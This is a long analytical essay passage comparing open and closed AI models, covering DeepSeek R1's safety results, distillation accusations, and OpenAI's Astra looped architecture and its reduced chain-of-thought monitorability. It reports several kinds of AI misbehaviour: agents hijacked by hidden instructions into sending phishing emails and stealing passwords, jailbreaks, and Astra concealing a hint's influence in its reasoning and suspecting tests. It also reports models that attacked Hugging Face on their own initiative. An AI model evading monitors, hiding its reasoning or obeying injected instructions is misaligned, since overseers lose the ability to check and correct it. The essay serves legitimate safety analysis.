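| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Best open models at the time | About 12 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Average from January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, all subjects | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2, all subjects | About 6 months |
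| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking skills | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.3, hacking skills | 6–7 months |

The estimates of twelve months and three months cover some of the same period, so they must measure different things. Epoch AI's newer estimates use an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, Epoch AI finds the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. Because scores are uncertain, an open model can count as having caught up even if its estimated score is slightly lower. If Epoch AI had required the open model's estimate to be higher, the lag for early 2026 would have been six months instead of four. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model released 3.4 months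 earlier.

CAISI borrows a technique from the design of school examinations, called item response theory. It gives each model *i* an ability *θ*<sub>i</sub> and each task *j* a difficulty *δ*<sub>j</sub>, and assumes that the chance of success depends on the difference between them:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

It then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the test results, and converts the abilities to a scale on which each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so V4 Pro would succeed about 7% of the time on a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time.

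CAISI (2026) concluded that V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of about two months. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On public sets of competition mathematics, V4 Pro matched GPT-5.5 or came within a few points of it. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another language, it scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78%. Developers can train towards public tests, deliberately or not, so Epoch AI thinks its own estimates may understate the gap. Those estimates also leave out unreleased closed models.

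Epoch AI's index is the best single measure for comparing the periods before and after R1. The average lag was slightly longer in early 2026 than over the previous three years, so the index gives little sign that publication brought followers permanently closer. Opponents of disclosure could reply that the gap would have grown much more without R1, because American companies have been buying far more chips. That may be true, but nobody can observe what would have happened. The lag may also not have shrunk because the leaders read DeepSeek's paper too. Epoch AI points out in its essay that well-funded companies can copy from poorer ones, especially when the poorer ones publish.

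A constant lag can still become more dangerous, because the abilities that spread are greater each year. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), treats the lag in hacking skills as time for network defenders to use the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. AISI had earlier measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, and by mid-2026 the lag had shortened. In April 2026, AISI recorded some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, in the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It could not tell how quickly open models would match them.

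### How safe the models were

Other developers catching up is a bigger problem if they neglect safety. DeepSeek gave some evidence on its own approach to safety in the supplement to the *Nature* paper. It wrote 1,120 test questions, half in Chinese and half in English, on discrimination, crime, harm to people and ethics. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was unsafe, and agreed with human judges on more than 95% of the answers that people checked.

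| Model | Unsafe answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 50.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 17.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 without DeepSeek's filter | 17.6% | 8.1% |
| R1 without DeepSeek's filter | 25.2% | 5.6% |
| R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5% | 27.3% |

The comparison is slightly unfair to R1, because the American models' results include any filters their makers run. But R1 also gave more unsafe answers than V3, which shares its base model. The rate of unsafe answers rose from 17.3% for V3 to 28.9% for R1 on questions about crime, and from 17.5% to 32.5% on questions about harm to people, but did not rise on questions about discrimination. Although DeepSeek had rewarded R1 for safety in its final round of RL, the increase fits the evidence in *ThinkSafe* that training a model to reason can weaken its earlier safety training.

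In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, DeepSeek describes R1 as performing exceptionally well on questions about crime, but without the filter, R1 had the worst result of any model in that category.

The filter checks each user's question against a list of sensitive words. If it finds one, it sends the conversation to DeepSeek-V3, which compares the answer with a set of written standards and decides whether to withdraw it. DeepSeek recommended that other companies offering R1 build something similar, but it can't make them do so.

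Showing R1's reasoning also made its output less safe. On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, R1 without the filter scored 58.0 out of 100 for safety when DeepSeek hid the chain of thought and 35.0 when it was visible. Many of the failures involved copyright, such as writing out song lyrics, but the reasoning that safety researchers found so useful evidently contained material that the final answers left out.

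On 30 September 2025 CAISI published its own evaluation comparing DeepSeek's R1, its May 2025 update and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It tested the models as agents, able to take actions such as sending email, and hid malicious instructions in the material they worked on. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as the leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. Both DeepSeek and CAISI found that jailbreaks worked far more often on DeepSeek's models than on leading American ones.

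CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, and the announcement had a political purpose. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. His description implies that DeepSeek is hostile as well as careless. CAISI's evidence for hostility was that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did. That is a reason to distrust the models on political subjects, but it is little evidence of any intent to harm. The hijacking results are more useful because they concern a weakness that any user would want fixed.

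CAISI's evaluation came out eight months after R1. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI had tested R1 within a week of its release, but that Commerce Department leaders hesitated for months to publish the results. R1's open weights had allowed the government to test it quickly. By the time the evaluation came out, downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

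Later Chinese models had a mixed record. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks CAISI tried worked on the model. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved developing working attacks on software. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. In a joint evaluation with AISI, CAISI found that the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop the model from attempting offensive hacking.

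Chinese institutions have raised concerns as well. In July 2025 CAICT, a state-linked research institute, assessed the safety of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai). It rated nine as medium-risk and only three as low-risk, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* in the translation newsletter ChinAI. CAICT published most of its results without naming the models, so readers could not tell which company needed to improve.

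These findings support the claim that some developers near the frontier spend too little on safety. They are weaker evidence that publishing the method caused the problem, because DeepSeek, which published it, would have been just as careless had it kept the method secret. GLM-5.2 is also some evidence that a developer can make its models safer while catching up.

### What misuse would look like

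CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards using only prompts. People who download the weights can also remove the safeguards, so the model is at least as easy to misuse as it was in these tests.

Other tests indicate how useful such models might be to an attacker. AISI ran models through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released less than seven months earlier. A long attempt cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which got less far. The simulation had no defenders, so a real network would be harder to attack. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its research, includes an October 2026 finding that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the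 updates, at about $1,000 for each of six releases.

Tests like these show what attackers could do, but not how often they have done it. A company that runs a closed model can search its own records for misuse, report what it finds and ban the users responsible. Nobody holds such records for a model that people run privately. Few reports of crimes committed with R1 would therefore be weak evidence that few had taken place.

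Defenders can use the same models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article answered that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can change its defences. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a remedy will spread, and in hospitals it may spread too slowly to keep up with attackers.

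### Whether R1 sped up the race

R1 also put pressure on the leading American companies. In late January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called R1 impressive and wrote that OpenAI would bring forward some of its releases. His statement is direct evidence that a follower's success makes the leader hurry. It is unclear which releases he meant. OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January, eleven days after R1, but it had announced in December that the model would be ready around then. Outsiders do not know whether OpenAI shortened any safety tests.

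It is also unclear whether the published method caused the pressure. OpenAI already knew how to train a reasoning model, so the method was mainly new to other companies. R1 threatened OpenAI's business because it was nearly as good as o1 and anyone could download it or use it cheaply. DeepSeek would have created most of that pressure by releasing the weights without describing the training, and some of it by selling a closed model at a low price.

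Competition also led companies to reveal more of their models' reasoning. R1 showed users its whole chain of thought, and in February 2025 OpenAI began showing o3-mini users more detailed summaries, though still not the raw text. Later that month Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which let users read its reasoning. Altman said at the end of January that OpenAI needed a different approach to open source, and in August the company released the weights of its gpt-oss models. OpenAI might have taken some of these steps anyway, but R1 gave it a strong commercial reason to do so. Safety researchers benefited. For example, Golechha and colleagues used OpenAI's open-weight models to try to reproduce Anthropic's findings on reward hacking.

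The race after R1 probably took some time away from safety work and made some models easier to study. How much safety work was lost is unknown, because only the companies can say what they would have tested with a few more weeks.

### Distillation without permission

Keeping a training method secret does not stop competitors from distilling the model. The disagreement over whether DeepSeek had copied from OpenAI in this way continued after the *Nature* review. On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent the US House of Representatives' committee on China a memo accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on abilities that American companies had developed. According to Bloomberg's account in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI had been raising the issue privately since shortly after R1's release, and said it had detected new, disguised ways of getting round its defences. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's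 DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), from a Washington think tank, argued that distillation lets Chinese companies get round US export limits on advanced chips.

Anthropic gave more detail eleven days later in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. All three companies are Chinese, and Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It alleged that they got access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

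Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which would produce chains of thought to train on. It said DeepSeek also used Claude to grade answers during RL and to write politically safe replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders. It also alleged that Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning, and that MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic said it identified the companies from internet addresses and account details, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Its post describes this evidence without reproducing it, so outsiders cannot check the attributions.

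Mahmood (2026), in testimony to the House committee, listed Google and xAI among the other American companies that have made similar accusations. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that in April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, wrote a memo naming China among the countries engaged in such campaigns and warning that the campaigns let developers strip out safety measures.

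Mahmood told Congress that DeepSeek had made R1 through a distillation attack, a stronger claim than the public evidence supports. DeepSeek's most detailed response to such accusations is still the denial it gave *Nature*'s referees in 2025. That denial concerned V3 and R1, so it does not settle what the company did with Claude's outputs afterwards.

Anthropic acknowledges that companies widely and legitimately distill their own models, and Fortune (2026) raised the difficulty of separating misconduct from standard industry practice. Using fraudulent accounts is a clearer offence than distillation itself. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome. It used the episode to argue for tighter limits on chip exports and attributed a significant part of the Chinese companies' progress to copying.

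By a rough estimate, copying from Claude could explain much more of MiniMax's progress than of DeepSeek's. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens, and that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion from Claude. That would be about 7,700 tokens per exchange. At that length, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would total just over 1 billion tokens, about a quarter of what distilling R1 takes. But DeepSeek may have chosen its questions carefully, and Anthropic may not have detected every exchange.

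The threat of distillation gives companies a reason to hide their models' reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1. If American companies respond by showing less of it, outside researchers will lose some of the access they gained through competition from R1.

### Staff, chips and the value of a recipe

Ideas also spread through people. Epoch AI's essay mentions researchers who gossip, who leave leading companies for smaller ones, such as those who went from OpenAI to the French company Mistral, and who work out a method from public hints. A small academic team with limited public information came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Leading companies also gain when researchers move. They pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living, and most Chinese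 AI researchers who go to American institutions stay in the United States.

Epoch AI doubts that any of this can make up for a tenfold difference in compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Even if a follower learned a new method on the day a model came out, it would need perhaps three months to train its own model, while the leader kept improving. The follower would also have to run experiments to adapt the method. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that published research has not spared them most of the cost of experimenting. Distillation helps more, and Epoch AI guesses that it can cut the compute a follower needs severalfold, though probably not tenfold.

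These limits make it less likely that publication will help a poor developer overtake the leader, but they are much less reassuring about a rich one. A large company or government that already has the chips could gain months from a recipe for a new paradigm, and Epoch AI acknowledges that a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models might be an exception to its conclusion. Compute also does little to limit people who only want to use a model, since training one costs millions of dollars but running one can cost very little.

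The gap could widen if leading companies use their best models to speed up research, as Epoch AI expects them to do increasingly over the next few years. They could also limit those models to internal use or chosen customers, so that followers could not distil the models and outside researchers could not test them.

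## OpenAI's Astra: an undisclosed change to how a model reasons

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely deployed model at the time, without describing its architecture. A leak two days earlier had suggested that OpenAI had changed the architecture in a way that could make the model's reasoning harder to read.

### The leak and OpenAI's reply

The leak came in The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, a news report of 1 September, which described a technique that had improved Astra's performance but meant the model would reveal less of its thinking. Hashim (2026) reports, in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, that an unnamed person who knew about Astra's development said OpenAI was using recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer. Neuralese is a nickname for a model's internal reasoning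 in a form people can't read.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Kokotajlo's first response was three swear words. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now runs an AI standards nonprofit, thought OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry" (Kahn, 2026, *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*).

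The redline was closer to a recommendation. The closest written version was probably the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026). The forum, an industry body that OpenAI helped to found, advised developers to prefer, all else equal, architectures that have to write out long reasoning, until researchers could learn as much by looking inside models. Korbak and colleagues had given the reason in a 2025 paper, where they warned that a different architecture could remove the need for models to write their reasoning down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-authored that paper, as did Greenblatt and Kokotajlo.

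The 2025 paper also recommended that developers evaluate and report how monitorable their models were. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that under the EU's code of practice, these reports go to the EU's AI Office. The office may therefore learn things about Astra that outside researchers do not.

Pachocki replied to the leak within hours. He wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting", and wrote that the depth of computation in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. He did not deny that Astra used recurrence. He expected chain-of-thought monitoring to get harder, but for reasons unrelated to architecture. According to Kahn, he also said that OpenAI would share more details of the architecture in the future. When Hashim asked for those details,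 OpenAI referred him to Pachocki's post.

### How recurrent depth works

An ordinary transformer passes data through its stack of layers once for each word it writes. Each layer builds on the results of earlier layers, so the number of layers limits how many steps of reasoning the model can do internally. To do more steps, it has to write down an intermediate result, because that is the only way to get a result from a late layer back to an early one. The written result enters the first layer with the rest of the text when the model works on its next word.

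A looped transformer sends the data back through some of its layers before it writes anything. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, define the model's effective depth as:

$$L_{\text{eff}} = L_{\text{fixed}} + T \times L_{\text{loop}}$$

*L*<sub>fixed</sub> is the number of layers the data passes through once, *L*<sub>loop</sub> is the number of layers in the loop, and *T* is the number of times the model runs the loop. A model with 20 fixed layers and 40 looped ones has an effective depth of 60 with one pass, 20 + 3 × 40 = 140 with three, and 340 with eight. The weights are the same in each case, but each extra pass adds computation for every word. At a depth of 340, the model could carry a chain of reasoning much further before it had to write any of it out.

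Companies like the technique because it gets better performance out of a smaller model. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a forum post from the day after the leak, includes an estimate that running the same block of layers twice makes a model perform as if it had 1.38 times as many weights. The post also reports that The Information likened OpenAI's approach to the one in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025). That paper's model had 3.5 billion weights. It was trained with a varying number of loops, 32 on average, and could use 64 once trained.

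Looping does not necessarily make a model harder to monitor than an ordinary model of the same depth. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* gives the example of a developer who replaces 120 layers with two passes through 60, which leaves the depth unchanged. But a developer who wants a deeper ordinary model has to train one, at great expense, whereas a looped model may need only a higher setting for the number of loops. Greenblatt complained that Pachocki's statement was consistent with a "dial" that OpenAI had set low for now. He wanted to know whether OpenAI could easily run Astra at a much greater depth, whether Astra was unusually good at hidden reasoning, and whether the design made it natural to add far more depth in the next model.

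Even doubling a model's depth could matter. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites research on open-weight models suggesting that 1.3 times as many layers doubles the length of task a model can do without written reasoning. If that held throughout, a model twice as deep could do tasks about six times as long. The estimate is shaky, and repeating the same layers probably helps less than adding new ones. By another, more reassuring estimate in the post, a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to evade monitors in one test of sabotage. But Redwood Research thinks that doubling the depth by looping would be equivalent to years of growth in ordinary models.

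The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving doubted that a limit on depth was worth much. He had asked experts on the theory of computation, who agreed that a limit has to be very low to rule out much. He called a depth in the hundreds "a fake bound".

### What OpenAI reported at the release

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with a long safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which found a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models. OpenAI's shorter *Safety overview* (2026) puts this finding among the most important facts about the launch.

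Most of the decrease came from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought were shorter than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and more often empty, so a monitor had less evidence. When OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length, much, but not all, of the gap closed. In one test on health questions, a patient's opinion influenced Astra's answers, but Astra justified them in its reasoning as if it had reached them independently.

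Astra could also control what it wrote in its chain of thought much better than Sol or the older GPT-5.5. OpenAI told the models to follow arbitrary rules there, such as using only lowercase letters. When the chain of thought was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra obeyed 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. When told not to think about a history question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the right answer.

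That example also shows how much Astra could do without written reasoning. AISI, which tested Astra before the release, estimated that the length of task the model could do this way had grown about tenfold. AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the test problems in training. It also did not have time to finish testing how well Astra could evade monitors while working as an agent.

OpenAI released Astra because it judged the model better behaved overall. When it replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses for serious misbehaviour and 73 of Sol's. A strict monitor that saw both Astra's actions and its reasoning caught nearly all the sabotage that OpenAI asked Astra to attempt. Mowshowitz (2026, *Astra is hard to monitor*) objected that some of the evidence for Astra's good behaviour came from reading its chain of thought, which the document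 presenting that evidence had shown to be less reliable. This objection applies less to the counts of flagged actions, though Astra showed more often than Sol that it suspected a test.

OpenAI was fairly open about what had happened to monitorability but said almost nothing about the architecture. The system card's account of Astra's training describes reinforcement learning in general terms and does not mention loops. OpenAI revised the card six times between 9 and 29 September without adding anything about them. Pachocki's essay *An Alien Mind* (2026), published on 6 September, gives no details of Astra's recurrence or depth. A month after Pachocki had promised more detail, none had appeared, and on 2 October Wang and colleagues still described Astra's looped architecture as speculation.

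Pachocki's essay does reveal that in mid-2023, more than a year before it announced o1, OpenAI saw the first convincing results from training models to reason. Its total lead over DeepSeek was therefore about a year and a half, longer than Kokotajlo's guess about announcements would imply. Pachocki also wrote that OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought mainly to protect monitoring, and secondarily to prevent distillation.

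### Whether looping was to blame

OpenAI wrote that it was "quite confident" that architecture did not explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought, but did not say there how it had ruled architecture out. Tomek Korbak, the lead author of the 2025 paper and now at OpenAI, attributed the whole fall in monitorability to a jump in intelligence. Pachocki gives similar reasons in his essay, writing that models have become smarter without written reasoning and better at manipulating their own reasoning. He adds that their reasoning has become mixed up with messages to people and other AI systems, which developers have to supervise.

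The machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka took much the same view in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026). Wallstreetcn's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, which introduces a Chinese translation, summarises his argument that a more capable model makes fewer mistakes, so it needs to write out less reasoning. He pointed out that GPT-5.6 Luna used 80% more tokens than Sol to get similar results, and that nobody concluded Sol was harder to understand.

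Mowshowitz thought that growing capability could not explain all of the fall. It was larger than expected from the trend in earlier models, and nobody seemed to have predicted it. OpenAI had reported in March that reinforcement learning made models worse at controlling their chains of thought, but Astra got better at it during this training. Redwood Research called the cause unclear, but thought the public evidence was consistent with greater depth contributing significantly.

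OpenAI didn't plan to offer a version of Astra with reasoning switched off, but outside researchers quickly tested the model using instructions that stopped it from reasoning in writing. Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, found it much better than Sol at questions that require several facts in sequence. Greenblatt, quoted in Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026), said it seemed to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head". *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that, without written reasoning, Astra can probably complete tasks 15 to 40 minutes long half the time, though the test tasks were too short to measure this well.

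*Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes the test closest to the disputed point. The model had to follow a series of small sums and give the final value immediately. Astra could follow a series about four times as long as Sol could and seven times as long as GPT-4 could, which is surprising if Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4. According to the post, however, the result proves nothing by itself, since a larger and better-trained model might use the same depth more efficiently.

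These tests confirm OpenAI's finding but don't show what caused it. The cause matters because developers can avoid a bad architecture, but they would all run into a problem that comes with greater capability. Mowshowitz hoped that OpenAI was to blame, since a problem caused by capability would be much harder to fix.

### A test on other people's looped models

The obvious experiment is to vary the number of loops and hold everything else constant. Only OpenAI could do that with Astra, but ByteDance had released Ouro, a family of small looped models that let users choose the number of loops. Wang and colleagues at the University of Illinois published their study of Ouro on 2 October, a month after the leak.

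They tested two versions, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights, at the standard four loops and then at six and eight. The larger has 48 layers, all in the loop, so its effective depth rose from 192 to 288 and then 384. In five of the eight tasks, the prompt included the right answer, presented as the user's guess. In the other three, it included a condition that should affect the answer. Another AI model then read the chain of thought and judged whether it acknowledged relying on this hint.

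A model may get some questions right without the hint, so Wang and colleagues adjusted the score:

$$\text{score} = \min\left(\frac{F}{R},\ 1\right)$$

*F* is the share of correct, hinted answers that the monitor flags as using the hint. *R* is the share of those answers that the hint accounts for. If a model answers a question correctly in one of four attempts without the hint and in all four with it, the hint accounts for three of the four correct answers, so *R* is 0.75. If the monitor flags three of the four, the score is 1. If it flags only one, the score is 0.25 / 0.75, or about 0.33.

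The researchers also ran stress tests, in which the prompt told the model to keep the hint's influence out of its reasoning. Monitorability fell on three tasks as the number of loops increased. These are the smaller model's results on those tasks in one of the stress tests:

| Task | Monitorability, 4 loops | Monitorability, 8 loops | Correct answers, 4 → 8 loops | Average tokens written, 4 → 8 loops |
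|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% | 54.0% → 49.0% | 10,276 → 10,592 |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% | 52.4% → 59.3% | 7,082 → 7,432 |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% | 64.2% → 56.7% | 7,693 → 8,033 |

The model wrote slightly more at eight loops than at four, and its accuracy rose on one task and fell on two. Neither change explains the fall in monitorability. Across both models and all eight tasks, Wang and colleagues found no significant correlation between the change in monitorability and the change in accuracy or length. They think deeper models depended less openly on the hint. On one logic puzzle, the reasoning mentioned the user's guess 22 times at four loops and six times at six loops. At eight loops, the model gave the same answer without mentioning the guess.

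On the other five tasks, monitorability stayed roughly the same. Wang and colleagues also compared a different looped model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice, with six ordinary models of similar size or depth. Without a stress test, Nanbeige averaged 81.4%, and the ordinary models ranged from 67.2% to 76.9%. When the prompt told the models to hide the hint, Nanbeige scored 78.8%, and the ordinary models ranged from 66.2% to 79.3%. Wang and colleagues concluded that looping does not by itself make a model less monitorable. But the comparison included only one looped model, and the seven models differed in their training data and many other ways.

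The study is good evidence that extra loops can make reasoning less revealing, but it provides little evidence about whether they did so in Astra. The smaller Ouro model solved only about half the logic puzzles even when given the answer, and neither version could be trusted with the work that companies give to Astra. Wang and colleagues left out coding and agent tasks because open looped models could not do them. They also tested Geiping and colleagues' model, but it rarely used the hint.

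The researchers used only 50 logic puzzles, and their comparison included only those on which the hint helped at every depth. They also ran Ouro with more loops than its developer had chosen, which may make a model behave oddly. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many loops Astra uses or what share of its layers they cover.

The symptoms also differed. Astra became harder to monitor mostly because it wrote less, whereas Ouro wrote about as much as before but its writing revealed less. This is slight evidence against the same mechanism being at work in both, but small models may be too weak to reason without writing out their steps. A study of a much larger looped model could find either pattern.

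Wang and colleagues also cite a forum post of 18 September by Nick Kuhn and two co-authors. According to its title, deep recurrent models were less robustly monitorable in one setting. Outsiders had therefore produced at least two relevant studies within about a month. OpenAI had made the question urgent, but they could work this quickly only because other developers had published looped models and methods.

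### The fear that looping becomes normal

Several of the experts Kahn interviewed were less worried about Astra's own reasoning than about what other companies would do. They feared that if OpenAI used a little recurrence and suffered no consequences, its rivals might use more, until nobody could read any of the reasoning. Kokotajlo told Pachocki that OpenAI's restraint would not remove this danger. Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network in Washington, called the move "potentially reckless". He said investigators had relied on chains of thought to work out what happened in July, when several OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face on their own initiative.

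Both the critics and Pachocki feared a race. The critics thought OpenAI's use of the technique would encourage others, while Pachocki thought the reporting would. The leak also revealed that a leading company was using a technique anyone could already read about, which is the sort of fact Conjecture's policy would have kept secret.

Academics have studied looped transformers since 2023. Geiping and colleagues published one in February 2025, ByteDance released Ouro later that year, and Raschka described Nanbeige's design about two months before the leak. If OpenAI drew on this work, that would be a clear harm from publication, since researchers would have given a leading developer a tool that other researchers feared. OpenAI could also have developed the technique independently, and the public evidence does not show which happened.

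There is no clear case yet of an open model adopting looping because of Astra. The looped models that Wang and colleagues tested in October all came out before the leak. This is weak reassurance, because three months is about as long as a well-equipped follower might need just to train a new model, and companies with closed models need not say whether they have adopted looping. One reader of *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* recalled speculation from the spring that Anthropic's Mythos was looped, and wondered whether anyone had confirmed or refuted it.

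A race towards very deep loops may also run into technical limits. According to a research summary by Claude Fable in the same post, developers have used fewer loops as their models have grown. Ouro uses four, and Loopie, a model with 20 billion weights from July 2026, uses two. The post's own guess for Astra is three or four. If large models gain little from dozens of loops, commercial pressure will push companies less far than the critics fear. Nobody has published a test of this at Astra's scale.

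### What fuller disclosure would have added

OpenAI could have answered much of what Greenblatt asked by disclosing Astra's depth, how many loops it had used in training, and whether the model still worked with more. A fuller account of the architecture would also have let safety researchers build small models that resembled Astra and compare versions with and without loops. They can already build small looped models from published work, but they can't tell how far the results apply to Astra. DeepSeek's description of R1's training gave researchers a way to judge this for reasoning models.

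A single figure for depth can mislead without details of the design. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* raises the possibility that Astra's loops share stored results from earlier words. If they do, hidden reasoning might go deeper than the limit Pachocki gave. Only a description of the design, or an inspection by somebody OpenAI trusted, could rule that out.

Rival developers would have wanted something different, a reliable way to train a very large looped model. They already had the idea, and they had learned from the leak that it probably worked at the frontier. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* summarizes one study in which simple looped models with 318 million weights got worse between three and six loops and collapsed at nine. Publishing everything would have carried a real risk, because a recipe that avoided such failures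 at Astra's scale could have saved a well-funded rival months of experiments and would have made it easier for a careless one to build a much deeper model.

With Astra, the facts most useful for judging safety are mostly different from those most useful for copying the model. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published a week after the release, relies on this difference. It proposes that companies report how deep their models' hidden reasoning can go, for internal prototypes as well as released models, and have outsiders verify the figures. The verifiers could do this by interviewing employees, without seeing the architecture, and employees would also have a way to alert them to false figures.

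Redwood Research bases its measure on one from Google DeepMind, and counts the longest chain of basic operations a model can perform between pieces of readable text. For an ordinary transformer, this is roughly:

$$\text{depth} \approx \text{layers} \times (4\log_2 \text{width} + \log_2 \text{length} + 17)$$

Width is how many numbers the model uses to represent each word, and length is how many words it can take in. A model with 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and a length of about a million would have a depth of about 60 × (48 + 20 + 17) = 5,100. If it ran all its layers three times, its depth would be about 15,300. Redwood Research knows of no open model with a written chain of thought and a depth above 17,000, and would be surprised if any closed one had more than twice that depth.

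A rival could learn from a figure like this roughly how deep Astra is, but not how OpenAI trained it. Redwood Research acknowledges that its whole proposal, which also asks for evidence from stress tests and a published policy on architecture, would involve sharing some intellectual property. It also accepts that depth is only a proxy, since it doesn't reflect training choices that can make reasoning harder to read. A modest figure could even do harm if the public took it as proof that a model was easy to monitor. But Pachocki had already volunteered a comparison with GPT-4, and an exact, independently checked version would have given critics much more information with little extra harm to OpenAI.

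## METR's assessment of Anthropic: evidence shown to evaluators and withheld from the public

Redwood Research wanted outsiders to check facts about a company's models without making those facts public. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic allowed a similar check on a different question, whether AI was speeding up the company's research. It gave internal data to METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier AI models. METR published its conclusions on 5 November without most of the best evidence for them, which Anthropic had removed.

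The question matters for safety because AI that helps build better AI could leave less time to check each new model. It also bears on secrecy about training methods, because a record of how fast a company's models are improving, and why, partly reveals which methods work.

### What METR could see

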